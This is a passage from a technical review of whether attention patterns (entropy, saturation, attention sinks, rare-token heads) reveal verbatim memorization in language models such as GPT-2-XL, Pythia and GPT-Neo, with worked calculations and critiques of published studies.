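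In the pruned GPT-2-XL, memorized text had higher mean entropy but also more saturation, which can happen because saturation counts only the sharpest rows. For example, suppose 5% of rows are saturated on non-memorized text, with an entropy of 0.2, and the other 95% have an entropy of 3.60. The mean is then 3.43. If 6.6% of rows are saturated on memorized text, with the same entropy of 0.2, and the others have an entropy of 3.77, the mean is 3.53. These invented figures reproduce both the published means and the saturation ratio of 1.32. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro propose a similar explanation, that heads are mostly diffuse on memorized content but occasionally peak sharply, but they don't test it.

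The pruned GPT-2-XL, however, recited fewer than one in ten sequences from its memorized set when given a 32-token prefix. The comparison is therefore mostly between text the model used to recite and text it never recited, so the reversal is not a finding about recitation.

The paper also doesn't state the length of the texts, the base of the logarithm or which rows it includes, so it is unclear exactly what the published means measure. An average over every row of a 64-token text can't exceed 3.21 with natural logarithms, but all four means for the pruned models are higher than that. The texts may have been longer, the logarithms may have been to base 2, or the average may cover only rows from the continuation. The percentage differences don't depend on the base, but they could depend on the choice of rows. It is also unclear whether the control rows come from the original continuations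 or from the model's own output, which can affect the comparison.

### Predictable text as an alternative explanation

The control sets match the memorized sets only in size, so the two may contain different kinds of text. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) classified the memorized text of several model families and found that 76.3% of it in Pythia-2.8B was structural text, such as code and mathematical expressions, and only 6.5% was free-form prose. They drew the same number of sequences from each domain of the training data, so these are not the exact proportions in the public list. Still, a random sample of non-memorized text probably contains far more prose.

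This could affect the pruning results for the Pythia models too. Gates trained on Wikipedia articles would mark a head that mainly helps with code as redundant, and removing it would disrupt the model's continuation of code, whether or not the model had memorized that code.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) tested the public list more directly in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*. They took 10,000 sequences that the list labels as memorized by Pythia-1B and tested them on OLMo-1B, which was trained on a different dataset. OLMo-1B got at least 90% of the tokens right on 52.39% of the sequences, and it matched or beat Pythia-1B on 38.52%. Their examples include repeated "lorem ipsum", lists of consecutive dates, and numbered variables in code.

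Some of this overlap may exist because both models memorized the same text. The examples also include a Bible passage and the Mozilla licence, which are likely to be in any large collection of web text. Ghosh and colleagues therefore treat OLMo-1B's accuracy as an upper limit on what a model could work out from context. Even so, a model could probably continue a large share of the listed sequences easily without having seen them.

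GPT-2-XL can also continue patterns of this kind. In an example from *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), it continued a row of letters separated by vertical bars from L to W.

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) examines another source of easy continuations, common text that the model would produce in many contexts. It compares the probability of a continuation after its own prefix with its average probability after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. If both are high, the continuation is common in this sense. In the largest OPT and LLaMA models tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that the usual criterion labels as memorized were common.

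Their test would not remove all guessable text. Item 30 is likely to follow a list that has reached item 29 but very unlikely to follow a random prefix, so the test would still classify the list as memorized. A clean comparison of attention would have to exclude counting patterns as well as common phrases.

This matters only if predictable text draws sharper attention even without recitation, and there are signs that it does. In *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times*, Oh and Schuler (2022) measured attention in the top layer of the smallest GPT-2 model on stories and newspaper editorials. They left out the weight each token gives to itself and divided the entropy by its highest possible value at that position. The resulting entropy correlated at about 0.3 to 0.4 with surprisal, which is higher for words the model finds harder to predict,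 and at about 0.5 with a measure of word rarity. On ordinary text, attention therefore tended to be sharper at common and predictable words.

The correlations may overstate the effect, because Oh and Schuler summed the entropies of all the tokens in a word, and rare words usually have more tokens. But the entropy differences are only 1.7% and 6.0%, so a modest effect could explain them.

Repetition can also sharpen attention. *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (2023) shows that when a passage appeared three times in a row, induction heads reading the third copy attended to the corresponding place in both earlier copies. An even split between two copies lowers entropy without saturating the row, so repetitive text could affect the two measures differently.

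Even a change in coherence can shift attention entropy. *When Context Misleads* (2026) compared versions of short texts in which a word such as "again" fitted the context more or less well, and found that entropy at that word differed between versions in many individual heads of Dutch GPT-2 models.

Chen and colleagues (2024) found that next-token entropy was already lower in the prefixes of memorized sequences, before the model had generated anything. If an average over attention rows includes the prefix, some of the difference in attention entropy could come from the input text rather than the recitation.

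The pruned models give another reason to doubt that saturation is specific to recitation. Pruning stopped GPT-2-XL from reciting over 90% of its memorized set at a 32-token prefix, yet saturated rows remained 1.32 times as frequent on that set. If saturation were specific to recitation, the ratio should have fallen closer to 1. The remaining difference fits better with a property of the text itself, such as its predictability. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the pruned model may still have reproduced long stretches of many sequences.

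Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro call their account correlational and list a comparison with equally predictable non-memorized text as future work. A suitable control would be text from after the training cutoff on which the model has logit margins as large as on memorized text. They also do not describe excluding attention sinks, so a difference in sink mass between memorized and non-memorized text could by itself produce lower entropy and more saturation.

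### An apparent conflict

An earlier study, *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023), seems to show the opposite pattern. It fine-tuned T5 on several tasks and measured how much of the fine-tuning data the model reproduced. The rate was 22.33% for summarization and 8.27% for medical dialogue, but 0.80% for sentiment classification and 0.15% for reading comprehension. Attention was spread more evenly in the two tasks with high memorization and concentrated on a few positions in the others.

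This doesn't contradict the results for GPT-2-XL and Pythia-2.8B, because Zeng and colleagues compared tasks, not recited and non-recited text within one task. A summary has to draw on the whole input, whereas a few words may be enough to classify a review. Zeng and colleagues also observed similar attention patterns in T5 before fine-tuning. Most of the memorization they counted was paraphrase, and exact copies made up only 4.23 percentage points of the 22.33% for summarization. Their evidence is heatmaps of the attention from output tokens to input tokens, with no entropy values. It does show that memorization can occur in a task with diffuse attention.

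*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), which describes a technique for making a model forget parts of its training data, treats low attention entropy as a sign of overconfidence. The technique averages attention entropy over the heads of each layer and gives more weight to positions where the average is low. If predictable text also lowers attention entropy, this weighting would give more weight to counting sequences and boilerplate that the model never needed to memorize.

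## How attention sinks distort measures of concentration

Attention sinks could produce the differences that Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found even if no head retrieved anything useful from the prompt. In some models, about half of all attention goes to the first token, which usually has little to do with the next word. This weight registers as concentration in measures of entropy, saturation and cross-head agreement, so a small shift in it can look like a change in how sharply the model attends to the prompt.

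### Why heads attend to an irrelevant token

The weights in an attention row must sum to one, so a head can't switch off when the context contains nothing relevant to it. It can get nearly the same effect by putting its weight on a position whose value vector is close to zero, which makes its output close to zero too. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that in several language models, the first token's value vector was far shorter than those of later tokens. Setting that vector to zero barely affected the models' performance.

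*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends very sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head attends to the start token, a special token that many models place before the text. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token the shortest, so the head has a large effect after an apostrophe and very little effect elsewhere.

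Some tasks require a softmax head to form an attention sink. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, studied a task in which a model must output the average of the earlier tokens' vectors when a trigger token appears, and zero at every other position. A one-layer model that solves this almost perfectly must put nearly all its weight on the first token wherever there is no trigger. If it left weight on ordinary tokens, it could output zero only by shrinking their value vectors, and it would then have nothing to average when the trigger appeared. Ran-Milo also proved that attention can solve the task without a sink if softmax is replaced with a function whose weights don't have to sum to one.

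Barbero and colleagues offer a complementary explanation, which is that sinks slow the mixing of information between tokens. Every attention layer does some of this mixing, and in a deep model it can make the tokens' representations almost indistinguishable. When they changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the other tokens' representations changed much more without the start token.

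This account predicts more sinks in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues tested it with models of about 120 million parameters and found almost no sinks in those trained on 128-token texts, but many in those trained on longer ones. Álvarez Lucendo's models were mostly trained on 100-token sequences, so they may have had no sinks, which would help explain why the planted cues were so visible in their attention maps.

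The first token is a natural place for a sink because it can attend only to itself. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the sink in Llama 2 7B to this restriction. Every later token receives an average over several positions, which lowers the variance of its vector, while the first token's vector keeps an unusually high variance. A few neurons in an early feed-forward network respond to this vector and produce extreme values in a few coordinates of the token's hidden state (the vector that each layer passes to the next), and later layers then attend heavily to the token. When Li and colleagues prevented the eleventh token from attending to earlier ones, it also became a sink.

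GPT-2 forms its sink through the learned position vector that it adds to whichever token comes first. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, replaced this vector with the one for position 2 in the smallest GPT-2 model, and the average attention weight on the first position fell from 0.563 to 0.017. When they instead erased the first token's own embedding, the weight was still 0.561, so the token's identity hardly matters.

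### The size of sinks

The figure of one half comes from Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. In their standard 15-billion-parameter model, the first token received 46.7% of attention on average across layers, and 83% in layer 21. (Adding a gate to each head's output cut the average to 4.8%.) Barbero and colleagues instead counted the heads whose average weight on the first token was above 0.8.

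| Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Average weight on the first position, layers 4 to 11 of 12 | 56.3% |
| Qiu and colleagues' 15-billion-parameter model | Average weight on the first token, all layers | 46.7% |
| The same model | Average weight on the first token, layer 21 | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Share of heads with average weight above 0.8 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Share of heads with average weight above 0.8 | 73% |
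| Llama 3.1 405B | Share of heads with average weight above 0.8 | 78% |

The choice of rows affects such figures because early tokens have few other positions to attend to. Ran-Milo and colleagues therefore used only the second half of each 40-token text. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, leave out only the first row and define sink mass as the average weight on the first position. Because other positions can also be sinks, a more useful definition here is the total weight that a row gives to all sink positions.

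### Splitting the entropy of a row

The effect of a sink on entropy can be calculated exactly. Suppose a row gives weight s to a sink and weights aⱼ to the other positions, which add up to 1 − s. Dividing each of these by 1 − s gives a new set of weights bⱼ that sum to one. They describe how the head divides its attention among everything except the sink. Substituting aⱼ = (1 − s)bⱼ into the entropy formula gives

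H = −s log s − Σ (1 − s) bⱼ log((1 − s) bⱼ)

The logarithm of the product splits into two parts, and because the bⱼ sum to one, this becomes

H = h(s) + (1 − s) H_rest

where h(s) = −s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s) and H_rest = −Σ bⱼ log bⱼ. The first term is the entropy of the choice between the sink and everything else. The second is the entropy of the remaining attention, scaled down by its share of the row. (If there are several sinks, there is a third term, s times the entropy of the split between them.)

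The head's output splits in a similar way. Fu and colleagues show that when the sink's value vector is close to zero, the output is approximately (1 − s) Σ bⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is the value vector at position j. The sink mass s therefore scales the output, while H_rest measures how widely the head spreads its attention over the tokens that affect that output. A claim that recitation involves sharp attention to the prompt is mainly about H_rest, but the published entropies combine H_rest with s.

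The table below shows five possible rows over 50 positions, with natural logarithms.

| Row | Weight on sink | Row entropy | H_rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink, with the rest spread evenly | 0.80 | 1.28 | 3.89 |
| Sink, with the rest spread evenly | 0.85 | 1.01 | 3.89 |
| Sink, with the rest spread evenly | 0.95 | 0.39 | 3.89 |
| Even split between the sink and one rare token | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.95 on one rare token, with the rest spread evenly | 0.001 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

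Raising the sink mass from 0.80 to 0.85 lowers the entropy by 0.27, although the head attends to the other 49 positions as evenly as before. That is twice the difference between memorized and non-memorized text in Pythia-2.8B (0.1325) and about twelve times the difference in GPT-2-XL (0.0222). A rise from 0.80 to about 0.825 would match the Pythia-2.8B difference, and a rise to about 0.804 would match the GPT-2-XL difference. These equivalents are rough because real heads vary widely, but they suggest that a very small increase in sink mass on memorized text could explain the whole result.

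The opposite error can occur when a head begins to retrieve a token and its entropy rises. Suppose a head has 0.95 of its weight on the sink and then divides its attention evenly between the sink and one rare token in the prompt. Its entropy rises from 0.39 to a peak of 0.69. If it then moves 0.95 of its weight to the rare token, its entropy falls back to 0.39. Row entropy therefore can't be used to distinguish a fully inactive head from one that is retrieving a single token.

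If recitation caused some heads to shift attention from the sink to a cue in the prefix, their entropy could rise while entropy in other heads fell, and the average might barely change. A small difference in mean entropy is therefore only weak evidence for or against sharp retrieval.

### Saturation and cross-head agreement

The saturation rate has the same problem, because a row with 0.97 of its weight on a sink counts as much as one with 0.97 on a rare word. The higher saturation that Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found on memorized text could therefore mean that more heads were retrieving something or that more were inactive.

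The average head in Pythia-2.8B apparently saturated only about once per sequence, so rows with more than 0.95 of their weight on a sink must have been uncommon. (The average for non-memorized text is below one per sequence, so the counts appear to exclude the first row, which is always saturated.) Sinks could still account for all of the extra saturation on memorized text.

Sinks could explain more of the saturation in GPT-2-XL. Its memorized set had at most 5,590 sequences, so the published counts work out to at least 6 saturated rows per head on each memorized sequence and 3.4 on each non-memorized one. Many of these rows may be saturated on the first token, because the much smaller GPT-2 model has a strong sink and GPT-2-XL also has a learned vector for each position.

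Attention sinks distort cross-head agreement even more. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models. If heads behaved independently, two heads chosen at random would agree on the first token 96% of the time. Such agreement would mean that several heads were contributing almost nothing rather than retrieving the same cue.

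A simple check would be to record which position the saturated heads agree on. If the additional agreement on memorized text disappeared once sinks were excluded, it would be weak evidence of retrieval. The case for coordinated retrieval would be much stronger if the additional agreement remained and the heads agreed on an informative word in the prefix.

### Punctuation, line breaks and repeated tokens

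Excluding the first position doesn't always remove the distortion from sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that full stops and line breaks can become sinks in much the same way as the first token. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in Llama 2 7B, attention from the third layer onwards concentrates mostly on two tokens, both with extreme values in their hidden states.

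The position of a sink can also depend on how a researcher prepares the text. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that the extreme values in Mistral-7B appear at the first full stop when the text has no start token, and at the first position when a start token is added there. In an experiment by Barbero and colleagues, a small model that had always trained with a start token in first position lost its sink almost completely without one, and its predictions became much worse. Attention measurements from the same model could therefore differ between two studies only because one of them added a start token.

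This matters for recitation because most of what Pythia-2.8B has memorized is structural text, such as code, and memorized text also includes a lot of boilerplate. Such text has many line breaks and punctuation marks, often early on. If the first line break in a 64-token text is the sixth token, it can act as a sink for the 58 later rows, compared with 39 rows for a prose passage of the same length whose first full stop is the 25th token.

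An extra sink can make attention look sharper or more diffuse, depending on where its weight comes from. If it takes weight from the diffuse part of the row, entropy usually falls. But if it takes half the weight of an existing sink with a mass of 0.80, entropy rises by 0.80 × ln 2, or about 0.55 nats, and the row moves further from saturation.

The type of text can also change how often a head is inactive. Ran-Milo reproduces an earlier study's example of a head in Llama 2 7B that has varied attention patterns on code but attends almost entirely to the first position on Wikipedia text. If the memorized set contained more code, this head would look more diffuse on memorized text, while a head that specialises in prose would look sharper. The overall bias could therefore go in either direction.

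Some newer models have secondary sinks, which appear partway through the network. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, gave 11 model families long written solutions to mathematics problems and found secondary sinks in several, including Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Their main example is a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, in which the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 behaved normally up to layer 22 and then became sinks. Secondary sinks last 2 to 22 layers and take less weight than the first-token sink, which is weakest at about the depth where the secondary sinks appear. They were weak or absent in small base models, so they mainly affect measurements on larger and more recent models.

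Long runs of a repeated token can also create sinks. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* that the first attention layer in Llama 2 has difficulty distinguishing such a run from the first token of a text. The neurons that produce the ordinary sink then also activate on the repeated tokens, and later layers attend heavily to those tokens.

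Earlier research linked repeated tokens to leaks of memorized training text, but Yona and colleagues say the mechanism connecting sinks to these leaks remains unclear. Their example from Pythia-12B is closer to a paraphrase of a web page in the training data than to an exact copy. If a model did recite text after a prompt of repeated tokens, its attention might be highly concentrated on those tokens, which contain no information about the recited passage. A detector based on concentration could then flag the output for a reason unrelated to retrieving the passage.

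### Correcting for sinks

The most direct correction is to remove the sinks from each row and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one. H_rest is the entropy of the rescaled row, and saturation and agreement can be recalculated from the rescaled weights. In the earlier example, H_rest falls from 3.89 to 0 when the head divides its attention between the sink and the rare token, correctly reflecting that its attention outside the sink has become sharper.

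However, rescaling discards the size of the head's contribution. Take a row with 0.970 on the sink, 0.029 on a comma and 0.001 on everything else. After rescaling, the comma has 0.967 of the weight and the row counts as saturated, even though only 3% of the original attention was outside the sink. Nearly inactive heads could therefore dominate the results. Weighting each row by its non-sink attention (1 − s) when averaging would reduce the problem.

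The method also requires a list of sinks. Su and colleagues describe a common approach that adds up the attention each token receives from all rows and flags tokens whose total exceeds the average by a chosen factor. One study set this factor to 1,000, which is too high to flag any token in a short text. In a text of 64 tokens, the 64 rows each sum to 1, so the average token receives a total of 1 and no token can receive more than 64.

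Lowering the factor creates a different problem, because a useful cue can also attract attention from many rows. In Álvarez Lucendo's experiments, the planted cue at position 5 produced a bright column in the attention map, much as a sink would. A method that uses only attention could delete the evidence it was supposed to isolate. Relatedly, Su and colleagues define a sink by the mismatch between the attention a token receives and the information it provides.

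Wong and colleagues avoid this by flagging a token as a sink in a given layer if its hidden state points in almost the same direction as the first token's, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. A cue wouldn't be flagged merely for receiving attention. But the method depends on sinks having distinctive hidden states, and Sun and colleagues show that a change to a model's normalization layers can suppress the extreme values while leaving the sinks in place, so it would need checking on each new architecture.

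Reporting sink mass separately avoids some of these losses and would show whether memorized and non-memorized text differ in s, in H_rest or in both. For example, if recitation relies mainly on the feed-forward networks, more heads might be inactive, and removing the sinks would remove that signal. Both quantities have to be recorded for each row, because the average of (1 − s)H_rest can't be calculated from their separate averages. Averages over a whole model can also hide large differences between layers, as the gap between 46.7% and 83% shows.

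Another option is to multiply each attention weight by the length of the corresponding value vector and then rescale the weights to sum to 1. Sinks tend to have short value vectors, so this reduces their influence without requiring a list of them. Suppose the sink's value vector has length 0.1 and all the others have length 1. The entropy of the inactive head, which puts 0.95 of its attention on the sink, rises from 0.39 to 1.99. The entropy of the head that splits its attention evenly between the sink and a rare token falls from 0.69 to 0.30, so the head that is retrieving something now correctly appears more concentrated than the inactive one.

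But a value vector's length is an imperfect guide to its effect. A long vector may point in a direction that the head's output matrix mostly suppresses, and two long vectors may cancel each other out. If rare tokens have long value vectors, the correction would also inflate the measured attention to them on any text, which would seriously bias a study of rare trigger tokens. Because the weights are rescaled to sum to one, the measure also doesn't show how large the head's total output is.

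Random text provides a different kind of baseline. Li and colleagues note that sinks persist on sequences of random tokens, so a researcher could subtract each head's entropy on random text from its entropy on real text to remove the part of the sink that is always present.

A baseline measured on random text wouldn't remove the part of the sink mass that depends on content. A head that responds to apostrophes would probably be inactive on most random sequences, and sink mass can differ greatly even between two kinds of ordinary text, as it does for the head in Llama 2 7B that is active on code. Random text also lacks the regular line breaks and punctuation of code and boilerplate, so it would underestimate the effect of sinks on those tokens. Equally predictable unseen text, which a clean comparison needs anyway, would be a better baseline if its formatting were also similar.

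## Attention to rare tokens in the prompt

Entropy and saturation measure how sharply a head attends, but not which tokens it attends to. A head with ordinary entropy could still reveal recitation if it picked out the few words that identify a memorized passage. The main evidence for this idea comes from *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024), a study of the small open model GPT-Neo 125M. The study found a head that prefers rare tokens but did not show that the head behaves differently during recitation.

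### Replacing one token at a time

Stoehr and colleagues collected 13,450 passages of 100 tokens from the Pile, the public dataset GPT-Neo was trained on. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and counted how many of the next 50 it got right before its first mistake. It reproduced all 50 for 442 passages. For another 12,422, it got at most 10 right, and these passages formed the non-memorized set.

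They then replaced the prefix tokens one at a time with a random token from the vocabulary and let the model continue. In their main example, the prefix is a sign-up form for a newsletter about Washington politics. It asks for a valid email address and ends with "promotional offers via email from". The memorized continuation starts "TIME. You can unsubscribe at any time" and goes on to the terms of use. Replacing the word "email" about 20 tokens before the end of the prefix reduced the number of correct tokens by 45.

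This looks like a rare trigger token, but the example doesn't fit that description well. "Email" isn't an especially rare word, and the prefix contains it twice. Because the count stops at the first mistake, a loss of 45 also means that the model still got the first five tokens right. Those cover roughly "TIME. You can unsubscribe", which suggests that the model could still identify the passage without the replaced word. (The paper also prints an altered continuation of this passage that goes wrong from the first word, presumably after a different replacement.)

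The number of correct tokens can also exaggerate how much a replacement disrupts recitation. Another prefix, from a newsletter of *The Nation*, promises "three actions in your inbox every week" and later starts the same sentence again, which the memorized continuation completes. After one replacement, the model wrote "03 in your inbox every week" instead, but the rest of the printed continuation is identical to the original. This change reduced the count from 50 to 0, although the model recited nearly everything. The "03" may be the random replacement itself, copied from the earlier sentence.

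Some replacements did more harm. A list of Major League Baseball trademarks turned into nonsense about "the Koehlers" and Yamaha.

Another drawback of random replacement is that it usually puts a rare token where it makes no sense, because most tokens in a vocabulary are rare. A head that attends more to rare tokens would then attend to the replacement, and the recitation might fail because of the new token rather than the loss of the old one. Substituting common words would help separate the two effects. Stoehr and colleagues also don't report whether replacing rarer tokens generally does more damage, so the only evidence linking rarity to disruption is a set of examples.

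### Memorized passages are harder to disrupt

Averaged over 50 passages of each kind, a single replacement changed the continuation less for memorized passages than for non-memorized ones. For non-memorized passages, the comparison is presumably with the model's own original output, since that output never matched much of the real text. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that a non-memorized continuation can easily change to an equally likely paraphrase. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found larger logit margins on memorized text, which fits this explanation because a top choice with a larger margin is harder to overturn.

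Recitation is therefore not unusually fragile, but a single token could still trigger it. Suppose that one prefix token is essential and the other 49 are irrelevant. Replacing the essential token would lose 50 correct tokens and replacing any other would lose none, so the average loss would be only one token. A prefix with many redundant cues could produce the same low average. Telling the two cases apart would require knowing how the losses are distributed within each passage, and how often a single token accounts for most of them.

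Replacing tokens near the end of the prefix disrupted the continuation more, on average, than replacing earlier ones, so any test of rarity's effect has to compare tokens at similar distances from the continuation.

### How the study found its head

Stoehr and colleagues used gradients to look for the parts of the model involved in recitation. A gradient measures how much the prediction loss would change if a weight changed slightly. They divided each layer into 50 matrices, four for each of its 12 heads and two for its feed-forward network, and took the largest absolute gradient in each. Gradients were smaller overall on memorized passages but relatively larger in the lower layers.

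They also looked for weights that could make a memorized continuation less likely without changing the model's predictions on other passages. The value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 stood out in both analyses. The numbering starts at zero, so this is the third head in the second layer.

A value matrix doesn't affect where its head attends, so the gradients suggest that the head's output matters but give little evidence about whether its attention pattern is special during recitation. The evidence for the head is also mixed. In an appendix, Stoehr and colleagues copied internal activations between runs with the original and altered prefixes, and the results pointed to other components.

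A fine-tuning experiment supports the gradient method more generally. Updating only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients made the model forget memorized passages, with less damage to other passages than updating all the weights. Updating a random 0.1% did not work. But the selected weights could come from anywhere in the model's layers, so the experiment did not test the head itself.

### What the correlation of −0.97 measures

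The claim about rare tokens comes from the head's attention weights. In the newsletter example, the head attended to words such as "Subscribe", "Washington", "email" and "offers", whereas most other heads in the layer attended mostly to punctuation and common function words.

To test this more widely, Stoehr and colleagues ranked the prefix tokens of every passage by their frequency in the whole collection, from rarest (0) to most common (up to 49). They then added up the attention that each rank received at the first generated token across all passages. For head 2 in layer 1, the correlation between total attention and token frequency was −0.97, the strongest preference for rare tokens of any head in the comparison.

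A head can show such a high correlation without concentrating on a few rare tokens. Suppose its average weight falls in equal steps from 0.024 on the rarest token to 0.016 on the most common one. Once the sum over thousands of passages has smoothed out the noise, the correlation between rank and attention would be close to −1, even though the rarest token gets only 1.5 times as much weight as the most common. Ties may also inflate the correlation. Stoehr and colleagues note that tied tokens often leave some ranks with no attention. If these are mostly the highest ranks, the totals for common tokens would fall for every head.

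The more serious problem is that the correlation covers "every paragraph in our corpus", memorized or not, and only 442 of the 13,450 passages (3.3%) were memorized. The vocabulary count also supports the reading that all passages were included. The frequency ranking draws on 34,562 different tokens, while the memorized passages contain only 44,200 tokens in total. If the ranking used only those passages, nearly four in five of their tokens would have to be different, which is implausible for text full of commas and common words.

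The correlation therefore describes how the head behaves on text that the model mostly can't recite. The paper doesn't compare the head's attention on memorized and non-memorized passages. The released code, *Localizing and Controlling Paragraph Level Recitation* (Stoehr, 2024), includes a file of memorized passages only, so anyone making that comparison would first have to rebuild the control set.

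Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model might compute a signature of each passage from its rare words and use it to look up the continuation. The head could attend to rare words in every passage and still play this role, since the lookup could happen later, in the feed-forward networks. The head's position favours a later lookup, because with only one layer below the head, the model has had little opportunity to recognise a passage before the head computes its attention weights.

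### Rare-word heads in other models

Heads of this kind also occur in models that have no passage to recite. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied models that translate English into Russian, German and French. In every model, one head in the first layer of the encoder (the part that reads the English sentence) tended to give its largest attention weight to the least frequent words. In models trained on film subtitles, that weight fell on the rarest token in 66% of sentences and on one of the two rarest in 83%, excluding sentences whose rarest token was among the 500 most common. With the same exclusion, it fell on one of the two rarest tokens in more than half of sentences in models trained on a standard translation dataset.

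This head was the most important in its layer, as measured by each head's contribution to the output. But Voita and colleagues also found that its largest attention weight was low on average, while those of the other important heads tended to be high. A head can therefore favour rare tokens without concentrating its attention, so low entropy and attention to rare tokens need separate tests.

A follow-up from the same group, *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019), tested the influence of rare tokens more directly by preventing the other tokens in a sentence from attending to a chosen token and measuring how much their representations changed. Rare tokens had an extreme influence in the first layer of a translation model and in every layer of a language model. This effect disappeared in models trained with 10% of their input tokens randomly replaced, and the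 paper concludes that the rare-word head probably results from overfitting.

If so, attention to rare tokens might be connected to memorization, because a model that overfits its training examples may learn to rely on whatever makes each one distinctive. But that connection would come from how the model was trained. The head would still attend to rare words in a new sentence, so its attention wouldn't show whether the model was reciting.

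No one appears to have directly replicated Stoehr and colleagues' ranking test in another language model. The closest result is in *Recall and Regurgitation in GPT2*, an Alignment Forum post about GPT-2-XL. It reports that when prompts lead the model to regurgitate text, the last token's attention to a token corrupted with noise is more concentrated in the earlier layers. This is consistent with an early step that picks up a cue, but the corrupted tokens were chosen for the experiment and need not be rare.

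In Álvarez Lucendo's small models, attention focused on planted cues in synthetic data but not on identifiers inserted into natural text. This is some evidence against a general rule.

### Code in the memorized set

Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of the samples in Stoehr and colleagues' dataset are code snippets. If Dentan and colleagues used the released file, this figure applies to the memorized passages. The proportion is high even though Stoehr and colleagues had already removed highly repetitive passages and those containing words such as "href", "license" and "software".

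Two of the five memorized passages printed in the paper are web-page code, apparently from automatically generated software documentation. One contains the name "allclasses_navbar_top", which looks like an ideal rare identifier. However, replacing a variable name could disrupt ordinary copying within the code as easily as it could disrupt retrieval from the training data.

For this reason, Dentan and colleagues consider the finding about the head valid but unlikely to generalize to all forms of memorization. They link it to low-layer processing of guessable text. A comparison restricted to prose would show whether the head's preference for rare tokens is related to recalling passages the model couldn't guess.

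### Evidence that distinctive text is easier to memorize

Other studies did not measure attention but suggest that distinctive tokens help models memorize. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) found that a 355-million-parameter model trained on a set of Wikipedia articles memorized nouns, proper nouns and numerals faster than verbs and adjectives. The researchers suggest that names and numbers act as unique identifiers for training examples.

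In this study, "memorized" means only that the model's top prediction for the next token in a training text is correct, which is a much weaker test than recitation. The result also concerns the words the model predicts, and a model could learn early to produce the name "Washington" without using it as a cue for the words that follow.

Tirumala and colleagues tested cues more directly by placing a unique document number, with its own token, in front of every training example. A 125-million-parameter model then memorized the examples faster. Adding the new tokens to the vocabulary without using them also sped up memorization, but using them as identifiers sped it up further. Álvarez Lucendo found no such benefit from inserting identifiers in natural text, so the effect may depend on the model, the data or the position of the identifier.

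Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured rarity with a version of TF-IDF. The abbreviation stands for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", a family of scores that search engines have long used to find the words that distinguish one document from others. A word normally scores highly if it is frequent in the document but appears in few other documents. Morris and colleagues use a simpler formula that averages over all the words in a text d:

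TF-IDF(d) = (1/|d|) Σ log(|D| / tf(w))

Here |d| is the number of words in the text, |D| is the number of texts in the dataset, and tf(w) is the number of times the word w appears in the whole dataset. In a dataset of 10,000 texts, a word that appears 5,000 times contributes log 2, or about 0.69, and a word that appears once contributes about 9.21. (The scores printed in the paper run to over 78,000, far more than this formula can produce, so they must use a different scaling.)

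Morris and colleagues trained a 20-million-parameter model on 64-token texts with no duplicates. They measured memorization as the information the model had about a text beyond what a reference model trained on much more data had. Among texts with positive memorization, those with higher TF-IDF scores tended to be more memorized. The text with the highest score, a Japanese description of a hostel, was the third most memorized, and the model could reproduce all of it from a single token. Of the 20 most memorized texts, 17 contained tokens from languages other than English.

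This is good evidence that unusual text is easier to memorize, but it doesn't show that the model depends on one rare word. In the 10,000-text example, if every word in a 64-word text scored 0.69, replacing one of them with a word that appears nowhere else would raise the average only to 0.83. The highest scores therefore belong to texts that are unusual throughout, such as a Japanese passage in a mostly English dataset.

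We also can't learn about attention from a model's recall of a passage from one token. When that token is the whole prompt, with no start token before it, every head has to give it all its attention, whether or not the model recites. The token may well still identify the passage, because few other texts in the dataset would contain it.

Average token frequency doesn't distinguish memorized text from other text. In figures Chen and colleagues (2024) report for seven sizes of Pythia, the average token frequency of memorized and unmemorized text differed by less than 4% in each comparison, and neither group was consistently higher. But very common tokens dominate these averages, so the averages could hide a difference in the few rarest words.

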